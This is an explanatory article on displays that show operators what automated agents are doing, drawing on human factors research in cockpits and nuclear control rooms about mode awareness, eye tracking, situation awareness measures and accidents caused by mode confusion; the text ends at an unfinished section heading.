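# Displays that show operators what an autonomous agent is doing

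## What an agent display is and why operators need one

An agent display is a display, or a dedicated part of one, that shows what an automated agent is doing, why, and what it will do next. Ordinary displays show the state of the system the agent acts on, such as an aircraft's altitude or the pressure in a boiler. Human factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, have designed agent displays mainly for cockpits, nuclear control rooms and the remote command of military vehicles. In these settings, an automated system works by itself for long stretches while a person, the operator, watches it and is responsible for the result. The same arrangement has since spread to ordinary computers, where an AI software agent works through a task and the user who assigned the task is the operator.

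### A plant start-up

To restart a cold power plant after maintenance, the crew follows a written procedure of perhaps a hundred steps. For example, they start a feedwater pump, confirm that the downstream pressure has risen, open a valve, warm the main steam line no faster than a stated number of degrees per hour, and hold before continuing. With a paper procedure, an operator reads a step, turns the switch, looks at the gauge and ticks the step off before reading the next one.

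When an agent runs the procedure, it reads the sensors, starts the pump, opens the valve and moves from step to step while the operator watches the screens.

Halfway through, the temperature of the steam line stops rising. The temperature trend on the plant display goes flat, but it doesn't show which of several possible causes is responsible. The agent may have reached a planned hold, in which case nothing is wrong and the operator should leave it alone. It may be waiting for a stuck drain valve, and will keep waiting until somebody frees it. Or one of the line's two temperature sensors may have drifted high, and the agent is holding back the heat because of the false reading.

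If the hold is real, a line of text reading "Step 41: planned hold, 10 minutes left" would be enough to explain it. If the line read "Step 41: waiting for drain valve", the operator would know to send someone to the valve. A drifting sensor is harder to display because the agent has no record of a fault. At best, the display could show which reading the agent is acting on, so that the operator can compare it with the other sensor.

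### From acting to supervising

The plant had plenty of automation before the agent was installed. An interlock keeps the pump from starting while its inlet valve is closed, a controller holds the water level in a tank, and a protection shuts the turbine down if it spins too fast. These are examples of component-level automation, in which each automatic function is tied to a single piece of equipment. Agent-oriented automation takes over whole tasks, such as carrying out a procedure, much as a colleague would. *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (Skraaning and Jamieson, 2019) reports control room experiments that draw on this distinction. It matters for displays because a crew can learn an interlock's one rule once, whereas the start-up agent works across many pieces of equipment for hours, doing work the crew used to do.

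There is no sharp border between a paper procedure and a full agent. *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency in the Operation of Nuclear Plants* (Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe, 2020) describes two kinds of software that fall between them. A computer-based procedure keeps the operator's place, checks that the operator has the right component, does the calculations and hides steps that do not apply. An operator support system diagnoses faults and recommends actions, but takes none. If it could act on its own recommendations, it would be something like the start-up agent.

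Nuclear plants have a financial reason to automate more. Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe note that operations and maintenance are the largest cost for many American plants, and *A Level-of-Automation Testbed for Nuclear Power Plants* (2025) describes an economic need to consider more automation in the advanced reactors now nearing deployment.

Engineers call the operator's new job supervisory control. The operator sets goals, monitors the automation as it acts, and steps in when needed. Airline pilots made this change in the 1980s. Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, studied how pilots worked with the flight management system, a computer that can fly an entire programmed route. The pilot enters a sequence of targets, switches on an automatic mode (a state in which the automation follows one particular set of rules and targets), and then controls the aircraft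 only by instructing the computer.

Wiener, in *Human Factors of the High Technology Cockpit*, found that automated cockpits required less physical work but much more planning, choosing among alternatives and monitoring. He thought the same probably held for nuclear power, medicine and manufacturing. Much of the extra effort arises because, as Sarter and Woods point out, the automation has itself become a changing process, and its indications are a kind of raw data that the pilot must interpret. Operators therefore have to follow both the automation and the process it controls.

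In *Human-Centered Aircraft Automation*, a NASA study of automation in transport aircraft, Billings (1991) observed that highly automated two-person airliners had been flying for ten years while American accident rates held level or fell. He also pointed to a new kind of accident, in which the automation works as designed but in a mode that is unsafe for the circumstances. An Aeromexico DC-10 leaving Frankfurt and an Indian Airlines A320 landing at Bangalore both got into trouble this way. The ordinary instruments of a cockpit or control room are good at revealing broken equipment, but they do much less to help a crew notice that working equipment is doing the wrong thing.

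### Knowing the plant and knowing the agent

A supervising operator needs a mental model of the agent, which is lasting knowledge of how it works that the operator uses to explain and predict what it does. An operator with a good model of the start-up agent knows that it always holds at step 41, never skips a failed check, and hands control back if the pump trips. That operator understands why the temperature line is flat at step 41. An operator who believes that the agent compares both temperature sensors, when it reads only one, will be reassured by a false hold and not notice the problem.

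Researchers still argue over the term "situation awareness," but the most familiar definition comes from the engineer Mica Endsley, who proposed it in 1988 and developed it into a full theory in 1995. Slides from her firm, SA Technologies, describe three levels: perceiving the elements of the current situation, understanding what they mean, and projecting their status into the near future. The slides also cite her review of major airline accidents from 1989 to 1992, which found situation awareness to be a major causal factor in 88% of the accidents associated with human error. Missed cues are easy to find when a review works backward from a known crash, so the figure is better evidence that the problem is common than of its exact size.

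During the start-up, each level applies to the plant and again to the agent:

| Level | The plant | The agent |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | The steam line is hot and its temperature is steady. | The agent is at step 41 and has stopped adding heat. |
| Comprehension | The thick metal of the valves is still cooler than the pipe. | It is in a planned hold, which gives the metal time to catch up. |
| Projection | The temperatures will even out in about ten minutes. | It will then resume heating and, after that, open the main valve. |

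Conventional control room displays cover the middle column, while an agent display covers the right-hand one. A skilled operator who knows the procedure well can often infer the right-hand column from the middle one by watching which equipment moves, but this takes effort and relies heavily on the operator's mental model. Sarter and Woods attribute this burden to weak feedback from automation, which makes pilots remember more and rely more on their own understanding of how the system works.

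When the inference fails, the operator is "out of the loop", no longer acting on the system or up to date on what the system or the automation is doing. Barshi, in the air traffic safety magazine HindSight (2024), links being in the loop with having direct control of the machine. Someone who starts the pump by hand notices that it was slow to come up to speed, but an operator who only watches may never learn of it. Normal running hides this gap in knowledge until step 63, when the pressure drops, the agent gives up, and the operator must take over a plant without knowing its recent history. Losing direct control is only part of the cause. Sarter and Woods expected the loss of awareness to be worst where feedback on the automation's status and behavior is limited, and designers can change that feedback.

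### Three questions from the cockpit

The most quoted account of what operators want from that feedback comes from Earl Wiener, a human factors researcher at the University of Miami. For *Human factors of advanced technology (glass cockpit) transport aircraft* (1989), he followed crews at two American airlines for three years as they flew the Boeing 757, one of the first airliners with computer screens in place of many dials. According to Sarter and Woods, he summed up his results by listing the questions pilots most often asked in such cockpits: "What is it doing?", "Why did it do that?" and "What will it do next?"

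This is a summary rather than a measured ranking of questions, but Wiener's survey figures support the general picture. Among pilots with more than a year on the 757, about 55% agreed that the automation still did things that surprised them, and about 20% agreed that there were modes and features they did not understand. Wiener reports that these pilots were generally enthusiastic about the aircraft but had mixed feelings about workload, errors and the ability to manage the flight.

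The questions match Endsley's levels fairly well, and a later framework for agent displays, the Situation Awareness-based Agent Transparency (SAT) model, divides display content in a similar way. The match is loosest for "why", because comprehending the plant means knowing what a steady temperature implies, while an operator who asks why the agent stopped heating wants the agent's reason, which no gauge on the steam line shows. Some later accounts add a fourth question, about how the automation got into its present state, which would matter to a start-up operator who has just come back from a long telephone call.

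Sarter and Woods collected pilots' descriptions of such surprises and found that they could group them under Wiener's questions. Pilots lost track of which target the automation was pursuing. They saw it change modes without a command from them and could not say why. Because they had trouble following its present behavior, they also had trouble predicting what it would do next. Losing track of the mode can lead to a mode error, an action that would be right in the mode the pilot believes is active but is wrong in the actual mode. One of the causes Sarter and Woods propose involves display design. All the necessary data may well have been somewhere in the cockpit, but it was spread over several displays and many pages of a small screen, so the pilot had to find and assemble it, often in the busiest minutes of a flight.

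An agent display does that assembling in advance. The term comes from Skraaning and Jamieson, who ran three experiments with licensed crews in full-scope simulators, which reproduce the operation of an entire nuclear plant. In two of them, they made component-level automation visible to the crew. In the third, automation took control of plant operations and executed the procedures, and they represented it in what they called "dedicated agent displays". The crews in that experiment were in much the same position as the operator in the start-up example.

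### Seeing into and seeing through

Skraaning and Jamieson based their experiments on a design principle called automation transparency. Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe point out that engineers use "transparency" in two opposite senses. In human factors, automation is transparent when the operator can see its responsibilities, goals, activities, inner workings and effects. In teleoperation (working a machine from a distance), computer networks and mobile communications, technology is transparent when the user can work through it as if it were not there. For example, a remote-controlled arm is transparent when the person guiding it forgets the arm and seems to handle the object directly. To avoid confusion, the three researchers recommend calling the human factors sense "apparency", a word borrowed from a 1978 study of undersea robots, though they mostly keep using "transparency" themselves. From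 here on, transparency means making the agent's goals, actions, reasons and limits visible to the operator.

Seeing-through design is a reasonable choice if the operator never has to step in. Electronic stability control in cars, for example, silently brakes individual wheels to stop a skid. It saves thousands of lives a year, and few drivers would benefit from constant updates on what it is doing. The Boeing 737 MAX shows what happens when the operator does have to step in. Its MCAS function pushed the nose down automatically if a sensor indicated too steep a climb. Boeing treated MCAS as a fail-safe background function and left it out of the flight crew operations manual and the transition training. Designers had considered a warning light for MCAS failures, though not for its mere activation, and later merged that light into the failure indicator of another system. On two flights, in 2018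 and 2019, a faulty sensor triggered MCAS, and the pilots struggled against a system they had no means of identifying. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

The case is a strong warning against hiding automation that a person may have to counteract, but it is weaker evidence for agent displays in particular. MCAS was component-level automation, a single function acting on a single control surface. Skraaning and colleagues also raise the possibility that the hidden design might have been safe if MCAS had used several sensors that agreed with each other, so a display is one remedy among several.

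A display can also show too much. Skraaning and colleagues expect that showing every inner working of advanced automation would almost certainly overload its operators. For systems too complex to show in full, they suggest "attainable comprehension", which means giving operators enough to form a simplified account of why the automation acts. The start-up agent may evaluate hundreds of conditions before it opens the main valve. The operator needs to see the few that determined its decision, preferably before the valve moves.

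## How operators form a picture of the agent, and how it is measured

Operators rarely read a display from top to bottom. For example, an operator who knows that the start-up agent is due to hold at step 41 glances at the temperature trend and the step line at about the right moment, finds both as expected, and turns to something else. This takes a second or two and relies on knowledge that isn't on the screen. Even a good display may make no difference if that knowledge is wrong, or if the operator doesn't look or misreads the step line.

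Most of the detailed evidence about how operators form a picture of the agent comes from airline cockpits, because researchers can fit a flight simulator with cameras that track where a pilot is looking.

### A lasting model and a picture of the moment

People use "mental model" loosely, both for what an operator knows in general and for what the operator thinks is happening now. *Analysis of Pilot Monitoring Skills and a Review of Training Effectiveness* (Mumaw, Billman and Feary, 2020) reserves "mental model" for lasting knowledge, whether of the autopilot or of the weather, and uses "situation model" for the pilot's understanding of the present and the near future. At the power plant, the operator's knowledge that the agent always holds at step 41 is part of the mental model, while the belief that the agent is four minutes into the hold is part of the situation model and will be out of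 date in a minute.

Pilots build the situation model by recalling the mental models that fit the situation and filling in current values from the displays, the radio and each other. They also use isolated memories that hardly amount to a model, such as noticing last week that a taxiway at this airport is missing a sign.

In the talk *What's it doing now?*, Mumaw (2000), then at Boeing, describes pilots as keeping two situation models at once, one of the airplane's state and one of the automation's state. To form the second, pilots draw on a mental model of the automation that they acquire through training, experience and other pilots' stories.

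When something goes wrong, an operator can often correct a faulty situation model by looking at the right display, but looking at displays does not correct a faulty mental model, because the operator uses that model to interpret them.

### Around the loop

Mumaw and colleagues interviewed ten experienced airline pilots about awkward moments in flight and described several step by step. In one, an airplane arriving into San Francisco is cruising at 31,000 feet and must cross a point called LOZIT at or below 16,000. The flight management system would start the descent early enough to meet that limit, but air traffic control asks the crew to stay high.

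The crew knows the rule of thumb that an airliner needs about three nautical miles to lose a thousand feet. To lose 15,000 feet they need roughly 45 miles, so they must start descending at least that far before LOZIT. This gives them a reason to watch the airplane's position on the map display and the wind arrow, since a tailwind would carry the airplane over those miles faster.

The controller releases them before they reach that spot. The airplane is now above its computed path, so the crew expects the automation to descend in VNAV SPD, a mode that holds a chosen speed, and to change to VNAV PTH, which follows the path, once the airplane is back down on it. (VNAV stands for vertical navigation, the part of the automation that manages climbs and descents.) The active and armed autopilot and autothrottle modes appear as short text labels on a strip called the flight mode annunciator. The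 crew knows which two labels should appear there, in what order and roughly when. If they look and see VNAV SPD, it matches their picture and they start waiting for VNAV PTH, but if they see anything else, they need to work out why.

The crew use their knowledge to form an expectation, which guides where they look. They interpret what they see and use that interpretation to predict what will happen next, and the prediction becomes their next expectation. Mumaw and colleagues call keeping this cycle going "sensemaking", and they argue that monitoring consists far more of sensemaking than of moving the eyes around the panel in an approved pattern. The crew can also receive information without looking for it, as when an alarm sounds.

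Operators often begin monitoring with incomplete knowledge of the agent. The Flight Safety Foundation's magazine, AeroSafety World (2008), quotes Boeing researchers who found that some pilots wrongly assume all vertical navigation modes take their altitude targets from the flight plan. A pilot who believes this will check the flight plan to see where the airplane will level off and accept the altitude listed there, even if the airplane is heading for a different one.

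Mumaw made a broader version of the same complaint in a talk. Pilots were generally good at the automation's basic features but had learned them as a limited set of procedures, without a framework for reasoning about what the system would do. Training for new cockpits covered how to use the automation but little about when or why, and airlines expected pilots to learn the rest on the job. That is hard when the cockpit gives little feedback on the automation's state. Weak feedback therefore leaves pilots uncertain on the current flight and deprives them of experience that would improve their mental model for the next one.

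A pilot may also know what to monitor but fail to monitor it. In 2009, the crew of Turkish Airlines flight 1951 was slowing down to land when two speedbrake indications contradicted each other, one showing the speedbrake armed and the other warning against arming it. A radio altimeter had failed, which made the automation behave oddly. The cockpit recording shows the pilots trying to understand the lights and finish a checklist while the airspeed fell below its target. The airplane lost lift and crashed, killing nine people. Mumaw and colleagues partly blame the crew's limited understanding of the autopilot, so two links of the loop, understanding and monitoring, failed together. An industry team that analyzed 18 such events found that the crew had been distracted from the flight path in every one.

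Dull flights are no safer in this respect. Laboratory studies find that people's performance on a task that involves only watching can decline within 15 minutes. Casner and Schooler found in 2015 that pilots' minds wander to vacations and family matters while they monitor, though pilots seem able to stay focused when they know a busy stretch is coming.

People can look at something without noticing it. Mumaw and Billman, in *Limitations on the Use of Eye-Tracking Data to Understand Operator Awareness*, describe an experiment in which almost half of the viewers following one part of the action in a video missed a "gorilla" walking through the scene. Their cockpit example is Spanair flight 5022, whose crew ran through the takeoff checklist without noticing that the flaps were in the wrong position. The plane crashed just after leaving the runway. A warning that should have sounded had also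 failed.

Operators must next interpret what they have read, which can be difficult when labels are short. On some Boeing airplanes, the autothrottle label HOLD means that the autothrottle has stopped managing airspeed. A pilot can read the word correctly and still believe that the autothrottle is controlling the speed. Numeric instruments raise a different problem. Airspeed always fluctuates a little, so the pilot must decide when a change is a trend.

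An error at any stage affects the stages that follow. For example, an operator who mistakes a stuck drain valve for the ten-minute hold has no reason to check the step line again for ten minutes.

### What draws the eyes

Expectation is only one reason for looking at something. In the 1960s, researchers began predicting how people watch a panel from the properties of the instruments on it, and they found that people look most often at whatever changes fastest. The psychologist Christopher Wickens later expanded this into a model called SEEV, after its four terms:

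- Salience is how strongly something stands out, as a flashing or moving symbol does.
- Effort is the cost of getting the eyes to it, which rises with distance and is highest when the operator has to call up another page.
- Expectancy is how often the thing changes. The name is misleading next to the loop above, since it refers only to a rate of change and not to a belief about what the change will be.
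- Value is how much the information matters to the task in hand.

A common form of the model is a weighted sum, in which S, EF, EX and V are a display's scores on the four terms and the small letters are their weights:

P(look) = s·S − ef·EF + ex·EX + v·V

Effort has a minus sign because it discourages looking. On the start-up display, the temperature trend moves all the time and fills half a screen, while the agent's step line is a few words of small text that change every several minutes. The step line is lower in both salience and expectancy, so operators will look at it only if they consider it valuable.

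Mumaw and colleagues grant that the SEEV model predicts eye movements fairly well but doubt that it explains much about airline pilots. The fastest-changing instruments in an airliner are also directly in front of each pilot, so expectancy and effort predict the same eye movements. Few things in the cockpit flash or change color, so salience has little effect. The remaining factor, value, is the only one of the four that comes from the pilot, and it is an input that SEEV does not explain. Mumaw and colleagues attribute it to the pilot's situation model.

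A later experiment by much the same group gives their view some support. In *Eye-Tracking Analysis from a Flight-Director-Use and Pilot-Monitoring Study*, Zaal, Lombaerts and colleagues put 19 first officers in a Boeing 737 simulator beside a captain who was secretly part of the research team and made scripted mistakes, such as calling for a flap setting too early. Pilots who caught the problem tended to shift their gaze to the relevant display, which was the flight instruments in some cases and the map in others, while those who missed it showed no such shift. The sample is small, and the pilots' gaze may have moved because they had already noticed the problem, but the pattern is what we would expect if value changed from moment to moment.

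Wickens's group also produced an extended model, N-SEEV, which predicts whether and how quickly a person notices a single event during ordinary scanning. The problem's basic arithmetic is easy to do by hand.

Suppose a display draws a box around a mode label for 10 seconds whenever the label changes, and a pilot looks at the label at random moments, once a minute on average. In any very short interval of t seconds, the chance of a look is t/60, so the chance of no look is 1 − t/60. Multiplying the chances of no look over all the short intervals in 10 seconds gives e^(−10/60), or about 0.85. The pilot therefore sees the box after only about 15% of changes. In general, if a highlight lasts d seconds and the pilot looks every m seconds on average, the chance of seeing it is 1 − e^(−d/m).

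| Average time between looks | Box lasts 10 seconds | Box lasts 30 seconds | Box lasts 60 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 seconds | 15% | 39% | 63% |
| 30 seconds | 28% | 63% | 86% |
| 10 seconds | 63% | 95% | over 99% |

These numbers are illustrative, because people don't look at random and the calculation ignores that the box itself may attract a look. Still, they show why highlighting every change is a weaker safeguard than it sounds. An operator who looks at random, once a minute on average, would miss more than a third of highlights that last a full minute, because random looks bunch together and leave long gaps.

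If two pilots each had a 15% chance of seeing the box and looked independently, at least one of them would see it about 28% of the time, but pilots probably don't look independently. In *Concurrent pilot instrument monitoring in the automated multi-crew airline cockpit*, Jarvis (2017) tracked the eyes of 17 Boeing 737 crews with and without the autopilot. When the autopilot was on, the flying pilot's average time on the attitude indicator (the artificial horizon) fell from about 213 seconds to 48, and that pilot's time on the navigation instrument rose from 18 seconds to about 53. The monitoring pilot's attention shifted in the same direction and ended up divided in almost the same way, instead of covering what the flying pilot was neglecting. Jarvis suggests that some accidents blamed on poor monitoring may involve two people monitoring in the same way.

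Designers can make a change harder to miss, within limits. *Attentional costs and failures in air traffic control notifications* compares five ways of alerting controllers at large screens. Color, even when animated, attracted attention less well than movement, and controllers sometimes missed a notification altogether. They missed none when a pulsing box, concentric circles or a change in the background drew their attention to the aircraft, but the circles and the background change were intrusive.

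Expectations also affect what operators notice. The meta-analysis *Predicting Pilot Performance in Off-Nominal Conditions* (2009) combines 35 simulator studies of rare events, such as another aircraft straying onto the runway. How often pilots missed an event depended heavily on whether they had reason to expect it and on where it appeared.

### Three false labels

Sarter, Mumaw and Wickens published the fullest test of pilots' attention to mode labels in 2007. Mumaw described the set-up in a talk soon after they collected the data. Ten captains and ten first officers from two American airlines, all of whom flew only the Boeing 747-400, each made a one-hour simulator flight from San Francisco to Los Angeles. An experimenter acted as the other pilot, and a controller in another location sent instructions. The researchers tracked the pilots' eyes and tested their knowledge of the automation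 after the flight.

The researchers also put three false labels on the flight mode annunciator. During the climb, and again early in the descent, it showed a pitch mode that would not normally appear at that point in a flight. Later in the descent, it showed an autothrottle mode that would not normally appear then either. The false labels did not affect how the airplane flew.

*Flight Crew Visual Scanning Techniques on Transport Category Aircraft* (Sarter, 2024), a University of Michigan review for the Federal Aviation Administration, reports that between 10 and 12 of the 20 pilots looked at the annunciator for each of the three false labels. One pilot noticed that the label in early descent was wrong, and nobody noticed the false labels in the climb or later in the descent. In total, pilots looked at a false label in 30 to 36 cases and realized it was false in one.

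Because the airplane behaved perfectly, pilots who trusted their altitude and speed readings over the false label weren't misled about anything that mattered, and some may have noticed an oddity in the simulator and kept quiet. Most of this defense doesn't apply to another event on the same flight, in which the label was correct and had a real consequence. Partway through the cruise, the controller changed the assigned altitude, and when the pilot entered the change, the automation went into a mode called VNAV ALT. In this mode, the airplane holds its altitude and won't begin its descent at the planned point unless the pilot does something further.

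Four of the 20 pilots got the airplane into VNAV PTH before the descent point, according to Mumaw and Billman. Of the other 16, nine looked at the VNAV ALT label but took no action, and seven apparently never looked at it. Many of those who failed to descend were surprised and couldn't say why the airplane had stayed level. A more prominent label might have helped the seven, but it would have done little for the nine, who needed to know that VNAV ALT meant the airplane wasn't going to descend.

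The pilots' general viewing habits fit these results. They spent 31% of their time looking at the primary flight display, which shows attitude, speed and altitude, but only about 2.5% looking at the mode labels at its top. Their glances at the labels averaged 0.4 seconds, compared with 0.6 for the other instruments on that screen. Sarter's review describes the same preference for what she calls raw data, the airplane's actual speed, altitude and attitude, in an earlier Airbus A340 study. The flying pilot in that study spent 4.7% of the time looking at the labels.

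A NASA simulator study of approaches with ten airline crews found a higher figure, with at least one of the two pilots looking at the labels for about 12% of the flight. The measures differ, since two pilots cover more time than one and approaches have many mode changes. It is therefore safer to conclude that time spent looking at the labels varies a great deal with the job than to treat any one percentage as normal.

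Relying on raw data is sensible as long as the data shows a problem early enough. Johnson and Pritchett (2007) tested this in *Experimental Study of Vertical Flight Path Mode Awareness* by having an experimenter secretly put the autopilot in the wrong descent mode during an approach, so that the airplane sank much faster than the pilots intended. Although the 12 airline pilots had a head-up display and ordinary instruments in front of them, ten didn't detect the high descent rate until the airplane had departed significantly from its path.

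### How often pilots check a change

In 2006, Björklund and colleagues measured how often pilots look at the mode labels when a mode changes. Twelve professional pilots flew a one-hour trip from Amsterdam to London in a motion simulator with Boeing 737 displays. Across twelve flights, the researchers counted 418 mode changes, 247 caused by the pilots and 171 by the automation. According to Sarter, the pilots looked at the labels within 10 seconds of a change in 47% of cases, between 10 and 20 seconds after it in 13%, and never in about 40%.

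The 40% figure appears to describe a single pilot, since the monitoring pilot checked 65% of the changes and the flying pilot 56%, an average of about 60%. The crew as a whole can't have missed more than 35%, the share that the monitoring pilot missed. If the pilots had looked independently, both would have missed about 15% of the changes, but Jarvis's crews tended to look in the same places, so the share that both missed could well be higher.

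Pilots checked the mode changes they had made themselves no more reliably than those the automation made. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that expectation directs the eyes, because a pilot who has just pressed a mode button should expect a particular label. Expectation can prompt a look, but perhaps these pilots were so confident of seeing the right label that they saw no need to check. Pilots who have pressed the wrong button most need to check the label, but they are just as confident as the others.

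In the 747 study, glances of 0.4 seconds filled 2.5% of the time, which works out to about one glance every 16 seconds. The random-look formula predicts that looks at that rate would catch 46% of changes within 10 seconds and 71% within 20. Björklund's pilots caught 47% and 60%. The comparison is rough because these were different pilots in a different airplane, and the near match at 10 seconds may be luck. If it isn't, the change of label did very little to draw pilots' eyes, and they mostly caught changes during ordinary scanning.

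Sarter reviewed about twenty eye-tracking studies, held focus groups with twelve aviation professionals, and concluded that nobody can yet describe good scanning in enough detail to teach it. Official guidance sets goals for pilots, such as staying aware of the automation's modes, but gives few specifics on where to look and when.

### Measuring what an operator knows

Researchers can't observe an operator's situation model directly, so they infer it from the operator's answers, actions or gaze. Each of these measures can reflect something other than awareness, or fail to detect awareness that the operator has.

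In a freeze probe, the researcher stops the simulation, usually blanks the screens, and asks the operator what is happening and what will happen next. The best-known version is the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT). In 2001, Diez and colleagues used the approach with five Boeing 777 pilots, interrupting them six times during two flights on a desktop 747 simulator. The pilots remembered altitude, airspeed and position quite accurately. They did much worse on the mode labels, and could report that some mode was engaged but not which one, especially in vertical navigation.

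The usual objection to stopping a simulation to question pilots is that it tests memory. A pilot who can read a label at any moment has no need to memorize it, and may work well with a rule like "check the label before each level-off". Recalling a label also doesn't show understanding, since a pilot could recite VNAV ALT and still be surprised at the descent point. Stopping the simulation interrupts the work too, which is a particular problem when studying automation failures that develop over several minutes.

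Some methods question operators while they work, with the screens still on. Researchers often time the answers, reasoning that someone with a good picture will immediately know the answer or where to find it. The Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM) works this way. This relies less on memory, but operators also learn from each question what to monitor. An operator asked which mode the autopilot is in will look at the mode label, and will probably keep checking it for the rest of the session. Mumaw and Billman recommend fitting the questions into normal work where possible, for example by having pilots talk each other through what they are seeing, so that no one starts monitoring just to be ready for the next question.

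**Self-ratings.** After the session, operators rate their own awareness on a questionnaire such as the Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART). Questionnaires are easy to give and don't interrupt the task, but people can't report what they don't know they missed. The nine pilots who looked at VNAV ALT but didn't act on it would presumably have rated their awareness highly until the airplane failed to descend. Sarter adds that people asked about their own scanning tend to describe what they think they should do. The same weakness affects the interviews Mumaw and colleagues used to reconstruct the San Francisco descent, which are good evidence of what skilled pilots know but weaker evidence of what they do when busy.

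**Planted changes** are faults or false indications that the researcher introduces to see whether the operator reacts. This method measures performance without asking the operator questions, and it produced some of the most striking numbers above. But a session has room for only a few such events before the operator starts looking for them, and people in a simulator already expect trouble, which probably makes them better at noticing it than they would be at work. A lack of reaction is also ambiguous, because the operator may have missed the change or seen it and judged it harmless. Changes with real consequences, like the VNAV ALT event, are more informative because an operator who understands them has a reason to act. Mumaw and Billman suggest that taking the right action at the right time may be the "gold standard" of measures, but they would still ask whether the pilot understood the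 mode, since people sometimes do the right thing out of habit.

The most direct test of an operator's mental model is to ask which mode will come next and what will trigger it, because no display shows the answer yet. Researchers tested the Guidance-FMA, an experimental redesign of the mode labels, with a quiz about what the airplane was doing. The 747 study ended with a similar test, in which the pilots explained how each vertical navigation mode behaves. The drawback is that a quiz prompts pilots to think about the mode. A pilot who can explain VNAV ALT at a desk may not think of it at 33,000 feet while a controller is talking. When an operator answers wrongly during a flight, the researcher also can't immediately tell whether the operator has a faulty mental model or has misjudged the current state.

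**Eye tracking** uses cameras to record where the eyes rest, for how long and in what order. Common measures are the percentage of time spent looking at each display, the delay before someone looks at a change, and "neglect latency", which is how long a display goes without a look. The record is continuous and collecting it doesn't interrupt anyone. A pilot who never looked at a label very likely doesn't know what it showed, although peripheral vision can pick up a moving speed scale without a direct look. Looking at a display doesn't prove that the pilot took in the information, because the eyes can rest on it while the pilot thinks about a radio call.

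Pilots who look at an instrument longer also don't reliably fly better. Mumaw and colleagues compare two studies with opposite results. In one, the four best of 20 pilots flying a manual approach spent more time than the others looking at the attitude indicator. In the other, which used autoflight, the pilots who looked at it more were the ones who continued an approach they should have abandoned. Pilots in the same study can differ by a factor of two in how they divide their time.

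Schwerd and Schulte, in *Situation Awareness Adaptive Alerting in an Aircraft Cockpit*, tried to estimate awareness more closely by combining the eye record with the state of the aircraft. Their system treats the value an instrument showed when the pilot last looked at it as the value the pilot believes. It then computes an "awareness deviation" of 1 − e^(−|d|/c), where d is the difference between that value and the current one, and c is a difference that would be large for the task, such as 30 knots of speed. If the speed was 300 knots when the pilot last looked and is now 330, the deviation is 1 − e^(−1), or 0.63. Once the deviation stays above 0.6 for two seconds, a computer voice calls out "speed".

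In a trial with ten pilots, the measure correlated strongly with performance, and the alerts helped pilots catch changes they couldn't have predicted. Pilots' opinions were mixed because there were false alarms and they couldn't tell what triggered the voice. Every pilot flew first without the alerts and then with them, so practice may explain part of the improvement.

The method works for numbers, which the pilot mainly has to read, but less well for mode labels, which the pilot must also understand. A pilot who had looked at VNAV ALT for four-tenths of a second would score a deviation of zero, meaning full awareness, and would still fly past the descent point. To find out why, researchers need at least the eye-tracking record, to show whether the pilot looked at the label, and the test afterward, to show whether the pilot knew what the mode would do.

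## Modes and how operators lose track of them

VNAV ALT, which caught out 16 of the 20 pilots in the 747 test, is one of many modes. An airline pilot has to know which modes are active, what each one will do, and what will make the automation leave it. A NASA study counted 289 rules for changes among the McDonnell Douglas MD-11's vertical modes alone, according to Aviation Today. The pilots' training material covered fewer than half of them.

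Modes let operators control many automated functions from a small panel. The power button on a universal remote, for example, turns off the television or the DVD player depending on which device the remote is set to, and most people who own one have turned off the wrong device. Cockpit automation also changes modes by itself.

### How a mode changes

The simplest mode change is one the operator commands. For example, a pilot presses the vertical speed button and dials in 2,000 feet per minute, and the airplane climbs at that rate.

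A pilot can also arm a mode, instructing the automation to enter it once some condition is met. An armed altitude capture does nothing until the airplane nears the selected altitude, then levels it off. The danger is that the condition may never be met. In 1983, Soviet fighters shot down a Korean Air Lines 747 that had strayed far off its route from Alaska with the autopilot holding a heading. According to Aviation Today, the crew may have correctly selected the inertial navigation mode, which would have followed the planned track. That mode took over only within 7.5 nautical miles of the track, and the airplane never got that close. If so, the crew had done what they normally did and had no reason to expect a different result.

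Automatic mode changes happen when the airplane reaches a target or loses a signal. On some airplanes, if the radio beam that guides a landing drops out, the autopilot switches to vertical speed mode and keeps descending at the same rate, so that the airplane will be in the right place when the beam returns. If the beam doesn't return, the airplane keeps descending until the crew steps in. A China Northern MD-82 approaching Urumqi hit the ground short of the runway after its autopilot disconnected and then re-engaged in vertical speed mode, descending at 800 feet per minute.

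The automation makes some mode changes on its own to keep the airplane within safe limits. On the Boeing 737-300, when a climb or descent is so steep that the airspeed leaves its target range, the automation switches from vertical speed mode to level change mode. The rate of climb or descent may then change sharply without any action by the pilots. Sarter and Woods received 28 reports from 737-300 pilots of surprise at uncommanded mode changes, and most were about this one.

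Early automation had few modes and changed them only when the operator asked, so a single indicator in a fixed place could keep the operator informed. Sarter and Woods argue that later systems have more modes, change them for several reasons, not only at the operator's request, and show them on several displays.

### One control, several results

The descent dial on an Airbus A320 sets either an angle or a vertical speed, depending on the mode. In January 1992, an Air Inter A320 was approaching Strasbourg at night in poor weather. The crew apparently wanted a descent angle of 3.3 degrees, or roughly 1,000 feet per minute at approach speed. The dial was in vertical speed mode, where "3.3" meant 3,300 feet per minute. The airplane flew into a mountain, and 87 people died.

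In a 1995 MIT experiment by Johnson and Pritchett, ten of 12 pilots did not notice that the wrong descent mode was active. They had commanded a flight path angle and got a vertical speed instead. The figure is for individual pilots, so it doesn't measure how often a full crew would miss the error.

The opposite arrangement, in which several different actions lead to the same mode, can be just as confusing. In the A320's open descent mode, the engines go to idle and the airplane keeps its speed by pointing its nose down. Sarter and Woods list three ways to get there:

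- pull the altitude knob after selecting a lower altitude;
- pull the speed knob while the airplane is in a mode called expedite;
- select a lower altitude while the autopilot is already leveling off near the old one.

The 1990 crash of an Indian Airlines A320 at Bangalore has been attributed partly to a mode change that the pilot did not expect. The pilot selected a lower altitude, probably without realizing that the airplane was within 200 feet of its previous target. A few hundred feet earlier, the same turn of the knob would not have changed the mode. Since the pilot expected no change, he had little reason to check the mode labels. The crew discovered the problem ten seconds before impact, too late for the idling engines to regain power.

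Mode labels can mislead in a similar way. The study that counted the MD-11's rules also found that many of the airplane's mode labels looked alike but could produce very different flight paths, so a pilot could read a label correctly and still know only part of what the airplane was about to do.

### Mode error and automation surprise

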